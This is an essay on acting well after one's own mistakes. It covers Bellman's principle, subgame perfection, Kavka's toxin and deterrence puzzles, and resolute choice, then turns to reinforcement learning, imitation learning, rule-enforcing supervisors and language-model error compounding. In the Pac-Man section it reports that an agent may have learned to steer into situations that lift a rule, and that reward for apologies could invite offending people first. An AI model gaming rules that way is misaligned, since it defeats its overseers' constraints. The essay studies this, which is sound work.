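In one of Bellman's examples, a man owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one machine. Each time he uses the machine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in that mine or breaks for good. Suppose it extracts half the gold and is equally likely to break in either mine. Bellman's solution then reduces to working whichever mine holds more gold. If Anaconda starts with 100 units and Bonanza with 60, the best plan begins Anaconda, Bonanza, Anaconda.

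Suppose the owner wrongly begins with Bonanza, which leaves 100 and 30. The second entry in his plan is Bonanza again, but by the rule he should now go to Anaconda. If the machine survives, he will have 50 and 30 left, as if he had worked the mines in the right order, and he can rejoin the original plan at its third step. The only harm from his mistake was the extra risk of losing the machine before he reached the richer mine. The doctor can't rejoin her plan, because no second dose will leave her patient in the same condition as two doses of A would have.

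A rule of this kind ignores how the agent reached the current state, so its advice depends heavily on what we include in that state. The doctor's state must include Monday's drug. If you have sold Fred's book, a state that includes only who now has the book and the money leaves out your promise, and therefore what you owe Fred. We have to decide on other grounds which parts of the past still matter.

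Bellman's principle can also be read in more than one way. In one sense, the doctor's policy of giving A on Tuesday whatever happened on Monday is optimal, because it ties for best if she follows it perfectly, even though it includes a useless dose of A after B. Evan Porteus's *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* (1975) gives a similar counterexample to one interpretation of the principle, in which the foolish act comes in a state the agent has zero probability of reaching. Porteus recommends using the optimality equations instead of the principle. To satisfy the equation above in every state, the doctor has to choose B after B.

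### Why a strategy covers a player's own mistakes

A strategy in game theory covers even the situations that a player's own earlier moves rule out. Someone who decides to stay out of a dispute must therefore also decide how she would conduct it if she joined in. This second decision can matter because her choice to stay out may depend on how other people would respond if she joined, and their response may depend on what they expect her to do after that.

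Suppose Ann claims that Ben owes her money. She can settle for part of it or sue. If she sues, Ben can pay in full or fight. If he fights, she can drop the case or go to trial, where both would lose a lot of money to legal fees.

| Course of events | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann settles | 2 | 2 |
| Ann sues, Ben pays | 3 | 1 |
| Ann sues, Ben fights, Ann drops the case | 1 | 3 |
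| Ann sues, Ben fights, Ann goes to trial | 0 | 0 |

If Ben fought, Ann would do better to drop the case than to go to trial. Ben would therefore fight and get 3 instead of 1. Ann would get only 1 by suing, so she should settle for 2. Her reason for settling depends on what she would do at a point she won't reach if she settles. If she preferred a trial to dropping the case, Ben would pay and she should sue.

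A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only her own. This game has an equilibrium in which Ann settles and Ben would fight if she sued. It has another in which Ann sues, intending to go to trial if Ben fights, and Ben pays. But in the second, Ben pays only because of Ann's threat to go to trial, which she would have no reason to carry out if he fought.

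In 1965 Reinhard Selten introduced what game theorists now call subgame perfect equilibrium to exclude cases like this. It requires each player's strategy to be the best response to the others' strategies from every point in the game onwards, including points nobody expects to reach. Ann's threat to go to trial does not meet this requirement.

We can't apply the test if we know only the payoffs from each pair of strategies. "Settle, but drop the case if I had sued and Ben had fought" gives Ann and Ben the same payoffs as "settle, but go to trial if I had sued and Ben had fought", whatever Ben's strategy is. The doctor's two best policies tie for the same reason. Selten concludes in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that a bare list of strategies and payoffs isn't enough to study this problem.

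In the same paper he proposed a stricter test, because subgame perfection doesn't remove every difficulty about the unreached parts of a game. We suppose that at each move a player has a small chance of choosing any available act by mistake, as if her hand trembled. We then keep only the equilibria that we can approach by shrinking these chances towards zero.

Suppose the doctor has a probability ε of picking up the wrong bottle on Monday and makes no other mistakes. A policy of giving B after B has an expected value of 10(1 − ε) + 7ε, while a policy of giving A after B has an expected value of only 10(1 − ε). With a 1 per cent chance of error, the values are 9.97 and 9.90. The two policies are equally good if she never slips, but any chance of a slip, however small, gives her a reason to prefer giving B after B.

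### What a mistake may reveal

Selten's trembles are accidental mistakes that carry no information about what the player will do next. He represents a player as a team of agents with the same aims, one for each point at which the player might have to decide, and each agent makes mistakes independently of the others. If Ann sues when she should have settled, Ben can treat it as a slip and expect her to choose sensibly from then on.

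Ben might instead suspect that Ann is irrational, or that she enjoys trials. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* describes a long dispute over whether we can consistently regard players as rational after they depart from rational play. One answer is to treat the departures as trembles, or accidental mistakes, but this becomes less believable as they add up.

In Selten's 1978 example, a chain store has branches in twenty cities, and in each city in turn a competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that city. If the competitor enters, the chain earns 2 by sharing the market or 0 by starting a price war. In the last city, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share. The competitor in the nineteenth city can work this out, and so can expect the chain to share there too, because a price war would deter nobody.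 The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first city. By backward induction, a competitor who has watched nineteen price wars should still expect the chain to share the twentieth market, though few shopkeepers would risk their money on that.

These difficulties raise the question of what the instructions in a strategy mean. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists officially interpret a strategy as a plan of action but don't use it as one. In his view, an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan together with the considerations that make it optimal. Ann's plan is to settle. "Drop the case if Ben fights" helps explain why settling is best for her, and we can read it as Ben's belief about what she would do. Ann does not choose Ben's beliefs, so it is misleading to say that she chooses her whole strategy.

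On this reading, an instruction for a mistaken branch may be only a prediction, but the doctor needs advice. "After B, give B" is good advice whatever caused Monday's error, because B is the better second dose. How well it predicts what she will do depends on the cause. She will probably give B on Tuesday if she misread a label and now knows what happened, but if she was drunk, a colleague might reasonably expect another mistake.

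Complete policies are also impractical. If the treatment lasted fourteen days, a plan would list fourteen doses, but a policy would need an instruction for each of 16,383 possible situations. Roy (2005) argues in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* that the notion of a strategy already captures the plans of ideal agents. He thinks plans have a further role for agents with limited reasoning ability, because framing a decision problem is as important for them as solving it. A real doctor will follow a short plan and think again if something goes wrong. Omitting the other 16,369 situations doesn't make her plan worse, provided she notices when she has departed from it.

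### Preferences that change

Backward induction is simple for the doctor because she wants the same thing on both days. The economist Robert Strotz, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56), studied people whose priorities shift as time passes. A man may sincerely plan to start saving next year, and then prefer to spend when next year comes. Peter Hammond, in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), used the example of a potential addict. She would most like to try a drug once and stop. Abstaining is her second choice, and addiction her last. But once she has tried the drug, she will want to continue. With illustrative numbers, her preferences might be:

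| Course | Value to her before trying the drug | Value to her after trying it |
|---|---|---|
| Try it and stop | 10 | 3 |
| Abstain | 7 | no longer available |
| Try it and continue | 0 | 8 |

A naive chooser adopts the plan she now likes best, without asking whether she will carry it out. She tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choice and considers only plans she would follow. She sees that she would not stop, so she abstains. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended a third approach, resolute choice. A resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops because that was her plan, although the drug has changed what she would otherwise prefer. By the standard each started with, the naive chooser gets 0, the sophisticated chooser 7 and the resolute chooser 10.

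Strotz also discussed people who make it impossible for themselves to change course later, as Ulysses did by having his sailors tie him to the mast. The addict could ask a friend to give her only one dose. She then can't take the course she fears, so she needs no resolution to avoid it.

Like someone who follows Feldman's theory, the naive chooser takes the best course still open at each moment, without asking whether they will finish it. This works well after a mistake, and also beforehand for anyone whose ranking stays the same and who acts on it. It fails the addict because her ranking will change, and the doctor who will give B on Tuesday because she will not act on her ranking.

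Sophisticated choice resembles actualism. An actualist would tell the addict to abstain and the unreliable doctor to begin with B. In both cases the agent treats her later choice as a circumstance outside her control.

But the comparison is imperfect. The addict's later self does what she then most wants, so on the usual account of sophisticated choice she makes no mistake in continuing. The doctor's values don't change. On Tuesday she would still rank A-A above A-B, yet she would give B after A. A sophisticated chooser who assumed that she would always act on her preferences would predict A on Tuesday and begin with A on Monday. To reach the actualist's answer, she has to predict both her future preferences and her failures to act on them.

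Sophisticated choice also depends on what the agent expects, while objective actualism depends on what she would actually do. If the doctor wrongly believes that she will give A on both days, sophisticated choice leads her to begin with A, but the actualist still holds that she ought to begin with B. The actualist can also say that giving B after A would be wrong, whereas a theory of rational choice may give no grounds for criticizing the addict who continues.

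Not everyone can be resolute, either. The doctor whose resolutions have no effect on Tuesday's dose can't get 10 for her patient by resolving to give A twice. Someone whose resolutions do work can secure A-A now, and a securitist would agree that she should follow it. So the choice between the sophisticated and the resolute approach partly depends on whether making a plan gives the agent enough strength to complete it.

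### When the best policy includes a harmful act

Stopping the drug is an easy case for resolute choice because most of us think the addict's earlier preference was the sensible one. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described cases in which the agent's preferences never change, yet the best policy includes an act that will be worse than the alternative when the time comes to do it.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because the rival would learn of it through leaks or spies. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, too late to prevent the attack. Suppose the attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 80. The chance of an attack is 1 per cent if the nation really intends to retaliate and 50 per cent if it does not. The expected harm is 1.8 units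 with the intention (0.01 × 180) and 50 without it (0.5 × 100). So the nation should adopt the intention, although if the attack came, retaliating would only add 80 units of harm.

Most moral philosophers had assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks deterrence is an exception. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a nation's intention to retaliate has a separate effect, which is to deter the attack and so make retaliation unnecessary. In the cases he describes, there are still conclusive moral reasons against retaliating if deterrence fails.

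A rational and moral leader has excellent reasons to form the intention to retaliate, but she also knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it, and Kavka argues that she therefore can't form it. Pledging to retaliate would only be an attempt to form it. She could instead hand the weapons to someone vengeful or to a machine that retaliates automatically, or she could try to become the sort of person who would retaliate. Kavka concludes that it could be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, and even wrong for a partly corrupt person to reform.

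Kavka removed the moral complications in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, you will be paid before the time comes to drink, and you can keep the money whether or not you drink. But by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this at midnight. He thought you would therefore be unable to form the intention, however much you wanted the money.

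David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion about the toxin. In his view, we should assess each course of action as a whole, and someone who intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it does far better than someone who never forms the intention. If you can see this at midnight, you can rationally form the intention then and carry it out in the afternoon.

Gauthier had defended carrying out failed threats in the same way in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He gave up this part of his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which adds the condition that completing a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than you would have been if you had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Retaliating after an attack does not, because the nation suffers the attack and causes another 80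 units of harm, and it would have done better never to have made the threat.

This seems a real improvement, but it is hard to see why the test should compare drinking only with having had no plan, as Gauthier suggests. In the afternoon, you can also compare it with keeping the money and pouring the toxin away, which is better than both and is available. Gauthier can reply that this option was never available to someone who expected at midnight to take it. That is a good reason to wish at midnight that you will drink, but drinking in the afternoon still brings you no further benefit.

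### After a resolute agent slips

The person with the toxin has made no mistake. She formed the intention and received the money, and drinking is the last step of the plan she has followed so far. The nation hasn't departed from its policy either, since its rival was the one who attacked. Even if Gauthier is right that such agents should finish what they started, it doesn't follow that the doctor should give A after B, because she failed to start A-A and so can't finish it.

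McClennen describes resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves, in which each does her part in an arrangement that serves them all better than if each pursued her own preferences. This does not support giving a second dose of A, because the doctor's Monday self has already failed to do her part and no one would benefit if her Tuesday self did hers.

A better argument for sticking to the plan after a slip would be modelled on deterrence. Suppose the doctor is careless and has a 10 per cent chance of giving B on Monday. If she resolved to give A on Tuesday no matter what, the thought of wasting the whole treatment would make her more careful and reduce that chance to 1 per cent. A policy of recovering from mistakes is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, while the stricter policy is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. So the best policy for her to adopt before she begins may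 be never to adapt to her own errors.

This is the most persuasive reason I can find for letting the ideal plan govern Tuesday's dose, and it shows that the recovery policy is not always the best one to have. But if she slips, she is in the position of the nation whose threat has failed. Giving A would leave her patient 7 worse off, only to carry out a threat that didn't work. By Gauthier's later test, she should give B. She may also be unable to frighten herself in the first place, for Kavka's reason, since she knows on Monday that she would have no reason to give A after B. And she could get the same benefit with less harm to the patient by promising a colleague a week's wages if she makes a mistake.

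Ordinary resolutions raise the problem in a milder form. Suppose a man resolves not to smoke this year and has a cigarette in March. He can no longer have a year without smoking, and he may conclude that he might as well have another cigarette. This is usually a mistake, because most of the benefit of not smoking in April doesn't depend on what he did in March. On any policy that takes account of his health, he should stop again.

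But his resolution may have worked partly because he allowed no exceptions. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people control themselves by treating each choice as a test case for many later ones, so that a single cigarette threatens the whole effort. If the man had told himself in January that he could always start again after a lapse, he might have lapsed in February. After the lapse, he needs to regain confidence that he will keep to a rule, and adopting a new, equally strict one may be the best way to do that. His reason to be strict then comes from what strictness will do for him from now on.

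### Only what the agent can still reach

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which rules out resolute choice. Under this principle, whether it is rational to choose an option at some point depends only on the parts of the decision problem that the agent can still reach from there. On Tuesday, after a dose of B, the doctor can reach only B-A and B-B, so the value of A-A is irrelevant to her choice. Once the money is in your account, you can reach only a day of illness or a day without it, so you should not drink the toxin.

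The principle is easy to accept when someone else makes the later choice. Suppose a new doctor takes over on Tuesday and finds that her predecessor gave B. Nobody would advise her to give A just because her predecessor had planned two doses of A. If the first doctor had stayed, she would have faced the same patient with the same drugs, so it is hard to see why her abandoned plan should make A a better choice for her than for her replacement.

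The one difference between them is that the first doctor may owe the patient an apology. Separability allows for this if we count the past wrong as part of the outcomes she can still bring about, since apologising for her own error is a different outcome from apologising for someone else's. A defender of resolute choice could likewise say that drinking the toxin after resolving to drink it is a different outcome from drinking it for no reason. If we allow every such distinction, separability excludes nothing. But the apology matters to the patient, who was wronged, whereas pouring away a toxin you had only intended to drink wrongs nobody.

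Brian Hedden goes further in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), arguing that what is rational for you at a time depends only on your mental states at that time. Your beliefs about what you thought or wanted at other times matter only in the way your beliefs about other people's attitudes do. One of his reasons comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine copied you and destroyed the original, philosophers would disagree about whether the person who stepped out was you. Hedden thinks this person could work out what to believe and do without settling that question.

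The obvious objection is that a person who considers only present reasons may make a series of choices, each rational at the time, that leaves her worse off than another series would have by her own standards at every stage. Hedden compares her to a group of people who each act rationally but together produce a result that none of them wants. We don't infer that one of them must have been irrational. Critics can answer that a person, unlike a group, has one life and can make decisions that her later self usually carries out. If she gave those decisions no weight, she could hardly write a book or train for a race. But someone who thinks only present reasons count can still give weight to a plan when changing it would waste time, disappoint other people or require thought she can't spare. She can't count the plan itself as a reason when none of these considerations applies, as in the toxin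 case.

Separability and time-slice rationality both support Feldman's treatment of an error already made, but time-slice rationality counts against his treatment of an error still to come. If Monday's doctor should regard her Tuesday self as she would another person, she should plan around Tuesday's mistake as she would around a nurse's, and begin with B. Feldman can accept the argument about the unchangeable past without accepting this one, because Tuesday's dose is still up to Monday's doctor.

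## How artificial agents are built to recover from their own errors

Anyone who designs an agent that takes a series of actions faces both questions about the doctor. The designer must decide what the agent should do after a slip and whether it should allow for slips it has yet to make. In reinforcement learning, where a program uses rewards to learn which actions to choose, two well-known learning rules differ in whether they allow for future slips.

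### Two rules for learning from experience

Both rules keep a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward that the program will collect if it does *a* in state *s* and then carries on. After each act the program receives a reward *r*, reaches a new state *s*′ and corrects the entry. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the correction is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max<sub>b</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

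In SARSA it is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The step size α sets how far each correction goes, and γ sets how much later rewards count (in full, if γ is 1). The rules differ only in how they value the new state. Q-learning uses the estimate for the best act available there, while SARSA uses the estimate for *a*′, the act the program takes next, even if it is a bad one. SARSA is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.

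The program will sometimes take bad actions, because it has to try actions to find out how good they are. Commonly, it takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and picks one at random with a small probability ε.

Suppose such a program treats many simulated patients, with γ set to 1. After A on Monday it gives B on 40 per cent of Tuesdays, and after B it always gives B again. Under Q-learning, starting with A is worth 10, because the best act on Tuesday is worth 10. SARSA's estimate for A rises after a good Tuesday and falls after a bad one, averaging about 6. Starting with B is worth 7 under either rule, so A ranks higher on Monday under Q-learning and B ranks higher under SARSA.

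A standard exercise called cliff walking shows the same difference. The program has to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the bottom row between those corners is a cliff. The code in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide. The program loses 1 point for every ordinary step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It picks its move at random 10 per cent of the time.

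Q-learning finds the shortest route, which takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 steps if it follows the top row. But while both are still exploring, SARSA does better, scoring about −25 points per crossing compared with about −50 for Q-learning.

A program that makes a tenth of its moves at random, with each of the four directions equally likely, steps off the edge on 2.5 per cent of the moves it makes there. It runs this risk on the starting square and on the ten squares above the cliff, so about one try in four ends in a fall. The edge is therefore a poor route for this program, though it is the best route for one that always takes the action with the highest estimate.

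### Possibilists and actualists on the cliff

Q-learning resembles Feldman's view in valuing each act as if the best available acts would follow it. SARSA resembles actualism, because it counts the agent's own later slips against the act that leads to them. These likenesses to theories of obligation are only analogies, since computer scientists devised both rules for practical reasons. Each rule's table supplies a policy and not just a plan, because it has an entry for every state, including those the program reaches only by mistake. Both rules can therefore adjust to slips already made.

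Feldman's distinction between the doctor's own mistakes and a nurse's also has a counterpart in Q-learning. Suppose the program chooses to go right along the edge, but a faulty wheel takes it over the cliff. Q-learning attributes the fall to "right" and learns to stay away from the edge. If the program itself picks "down" at random, Q-learning attributes the fall to "down", and the estimate for "right" stays high. Two Q-learning programs could therefore fall equally often but learn different routes, depending on whether the designer treats the fault as part of the agent or part of its surroundings. SARSA learns to stay away from the edge in both cases.

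SARSA is closer to probabilism than to the original form of actualism, because its estimates are averages over what the program sometimes does. A variant called Expected SARSA makes the averaging explicit by replacing *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) with the average of the estimates for all the acts available in *s*′, weighted by how likely the program is to take each one.

The similarity to Feldman's theory is also limited, because Q-learning finds the best policy only if the program keeps trying every act in every state. A program that always gave B after A would never learn that A-A is worth 10. On Feldman's theory, the doctor's obligation depends on what she can do, whether or not she has ever done it.

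If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both programs learn the short route along the edge. Goldman made a similar point about people when she argued that possibilism describes the obligations of a morally ideal agent. The short route is the right one to learn for a program that will stop exploring after training, but SARSA's longer route is better for one that will keep making random moves in use, though the designer should first ask whether those moves are necessary. The higher ε is, the stronger the case for the longer route, much as an actualist excuses an unreliable doctor from beginning with A.

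### Learning from an expert who makes no mistakes

A program can also learn without rewards, by copying an expert. In this method, called behaviour cloning, engineers record what the expert does in each situation and train the program to do the same. But a good driver, for example, hardly ever drifts towards the ditch, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer away from it. The program therefore gets something like a plan, when it needs a policy that also covers what to do after an error.

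Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the cost of this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that in situations the expert visits, the program departs from the expert's choice with probability *e* at each step. In the worst case, one departure leaves the program somewhere unfamiliar, where it goes on making errors until the end. A first departure at step 1 can then cost *T*, one at step 2 can cost *T* − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of at most *e*, so the expected extra cost is no more than:

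*e*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell give the bound in the simpler form *T*²*e*. Because *T* is squared, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the damage. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the sum above comes to about 5. If the program always got straight back on course after an error, the total would be at most 0.1.

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

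1. Train the program on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

The expert now has to say what is best from a position the expert would not have got into. The answer is the best course still open, which is also what Feldman says an agent should take after an error.

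In one test, a program learned to steer in a kart-racing video game. Training it on more laps driven by a human did not help, because the laps were similar and gave little guidance on recovering from mistakes. When trained with DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

DAgger's upper bound on the program's extra loss, compared with the expert's, grows in proportion to *uTe* instead of *T*²*e*, where *e* is now the error rate in situations the program itself reaches. *u* is the most that one wrong act can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A kart that has drifted wide can return to the middle of the track, so *u* is small. When a mistake is irreversible, as when the doctor's patient has been given a dose of A followed by a dose of B, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with *T*².

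Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that plain copying need not get worse as tasks get longer. Their result requires that training error be measured by logarithmic loss, that total payoffs stay within a fixed range, and that the set of candidate policies not be too complex. By contrast, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie studied robots and other systems with continuous movements in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). They found that a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth expert can do exponentially worse in use than its errors on the expert's data would suggest, even where small disturbances die away by themselves.

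Robot makers still collect corrections in much the way DAgger does. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot-control model that learns from demonstrations, from its own attempts, and from human operators who take over when it goes wrong. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks, and roughly halved its failures. The figures don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of practice.

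### A supervisor for Pac-Man

None of these methods includes a rule that the agent must not break. Several computer scientists have used deontic logic to add such rules, along with instructions for what the agent should do if it breaks one.

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues trained a program to play the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. Eating a food pellet earns 10 points, winning earns 500, and each time step loses 1. Touching a ghost normally loses the game and 500 points, but after eating one of two "power pellets" the player can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. After training the program, the researchers imposed a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts.

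The program's learned policy does not change. At each step, a separate module called the supervisor receives the game state and the list of possible moves. It uses a theorem prover for deontic logic to work out which moves the rules forbid, and removes those from the list. The policy then picks the best remaining move.

Sometimes no compliant move remains. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with an edible ghost at either end, it may break the rule by moving in either direction, or by standing still, since a ghost could move onto its square. The supervisor then scores each possible move by the number of rules it would comply with minus the number it would violate, and allows only the moves with the highest score. If several tie, the learned policy chooses between them. The supervisor therefore ranks the options that are left, as Feldman recommends after an error. But its ranking only counts rules,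 so a rule against killing would weigh the same as a rule against littering unless someone changed the scoring.

In larger tests, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trained the program on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 under each set of rules (*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*). The table gives the results for a policy that had learned to eat ghosts for points.

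| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep out of whole regions around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, but the ban ends after the first violation | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 |
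| Eat no ghosts, but after eating one, others of that colour are allowed | 90.6% | 1,216 | 68 |

Under the vegan rule, the program scored somewhat lower but won almost as often. The remaining 43 ghosts reflect a limit of the supervisor: because it looks only one move ahead, it can pick the least bad move once the program is in a trap but can't foresee the trap.

The researchers tried to deal with this by adding rules that, like the doctor's precautions, are meant to keep Pac-Man out of danger. The third and fourth rows of the table show how much a badly chosen precaution can hurt Pac-Man's chances of winning. In the fourth row, Pac-Man can't win at all, because some of the food lies in the forbidden regions. In the third, it could win without touching a power pellet but seldom does. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons for this. The rule creates four more places where ghosts can trap Pac-Man,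 and the learned policy doesn't account for the new rule, so it keeps ranking first a move that the supervisor blocks. The next best move may be to stop, so Pac-Man can stand still until a ghost catches it.

This second problem resembles the objection to possibilism. The policy rates a move by a continuation that will not happen, and the program ends up worse off than if it had planned for the interruption. Here a separate module, not a weak will, causes the interruption, so even a possibilist would say the policy should allow for it.

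### What an agent learns if the rule lapses

The last two rows of the table show what happens when a broken rule lapses. Under the first variant, one violation lets Pac-Man eat any number of ghosts for the rest of the game, as Zimmerman's all-or-nothing Kantian ranking did. Under this variant, Pac-Man broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Under the other, it broke the rule 57 times and ate 68.

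Most of the increase in ghosts eaten is what the permission allows. The number of violations also seemed to rise, from about 43 under the plain rule to 55 and 57. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the points for ghosts eaten after a violation affected the program's learning, leading it more often into positions where it could not avoid eating one. If so, the program was learning to get into situations that would release it from the rule. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because violations are so rare that the count could easily vary by a dozen from one batch of 1,000 games to the next.

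The worry is reasonable even without this evidence, because a learning program that gains when a duty lapses has an incentive to make it lapse. In Haji's view, ending a duty this way can itself be a breach, but a program trained on rewards will respond to that breach only if the designer penalizes it.

### Penalties for the second failure

In the same tests, Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man a contrary-to-duty rule to follow when it violates the ban. A supervisor can apply such a rule directly because the logic can represent it, but training an agent to follow one is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) explains why, using the rules "do *a*" and "if you don't do *a*, do *b*".

 

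If the agent receives the same penalty whenever it fails to comply fully, it gains nothing by doing *b* once it has failed to do *a*. Similarly, if a seaside-cottage inspector charged the same fine for every breach, an inland owner would pay as much for a white fence as for a black one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* suggests grading penalties by how much of the rule set the agent violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn such cases without a supervisor's help. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, then proposed counting violations, which makes the black fence worse than the white one, as the ranked view of obligation also does.

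*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) introduced another method, for reinforcement learning, named after a science-fiction device that limits what a droid can do. The bolt is a logical description of the desirable sequences of events. It can track facts that the agent has no access to, such as the age of each person the agent serves and what they have already received.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts the restraining bolt to social, legal and ethical rules. In this version, the agent minimises penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance, and the case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations. Penalties seem safer for these obligations, because an agent rewarded for each apology could increase its reward by offending people and then apologising.

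Because the penalties apply during training, the agent can learn to avoid a trap several moves ahead, which the supervisor can't do. But the designer has to set the right size for each penalty. In Pac-Man, a penalty of 150 points would not stop a program from eating ghosts worth 200. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan acknowledged that the earlier bolts relied on trial and error to set the penalties. This made it hard to enforce rules of different rank, and the agent had to be retrained whenever the rules changed. Their revision treats each rule as a separate objective and ranks the bolts.

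An agent that already has a model of what its acts will do can also use planning. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, rank the situations an agent could reach by how well the acts leading to them keep the rules. In one of their examples, a household robot should leave a valuable old vase alone, but should handle it gently if it can't avoid moving it. The ranking covers rules about how to perform an act, like this one, and rules about what should come before or after it, like Chisholm's. The agent then plans the course that keeps the rules best. Claßen and Delgrande also show how to build the rules into the agent's description of its actions, so that an ordinary planning program can use them.

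A contrary-to-duty rule, which says what an agent ought to do after breaking another obligation, is hard to test because a well-trained agent may never break the first obligation and so never show whether it would keep the second. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to make sure an order goes out next. To check such a rule in a small test environment, the researchers forced the agent to make the wrong move and then verified that the second obligation held from the resulting state. Selten's trembling hand, the assumption that players occasionally make mistakes, has the same purpose in game theory.

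### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model produces each step by continuing the text so far, including any errors it has already made. Two studies from 2025 examined how this affects performance. They concern accuracy rather than obligation, but they bear on the advice to do the best one still can, because that advice assumes an agent chooses as well after a mistake as before it.

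In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues set out to measure how long a model can carry out a plan correctly, without testing whether it can devise one. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and told it at every turn which words to look up. The model had to add those numbers to a running total. Accuracy fell as the turns went on, even though the task needs no outside knowledge and stays equally hard at each turn.

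One possible explanation is that models do worse with longer texts. To separate this from the effect of past errors, the researchers kept the length of the conversation history constant, varied the proportion of wrong answers in it, and measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. This also happened with larger models, but not with models trained to reason at length before answering.

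Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the result is good evidence that errors in the text cause further errors, rather than that some conversations are simply harder. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond adding numbers. In most real tasks, a wrong step also changes the environment, and a model might detect a failed test or a missing file more easily than a wrong total.

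Philippe Laban and colleagues studied more ordinary conversations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving arithmetic problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so splitting up the wording was not the main cause.

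The models often proposed a full answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and held on to that answer when later messages contradicted it. Their best attempts got somewhat worse, but most of the decline came from inconsistency, as the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Repeating all the user's information at the end recovered only part of the loss.

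Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation with a language model has gone wrong to start a new one and put everything they have said so far in the first message. A doctor who has made a mistake might similarly hand the patient to a colleague, who may be less likely to repeat it.

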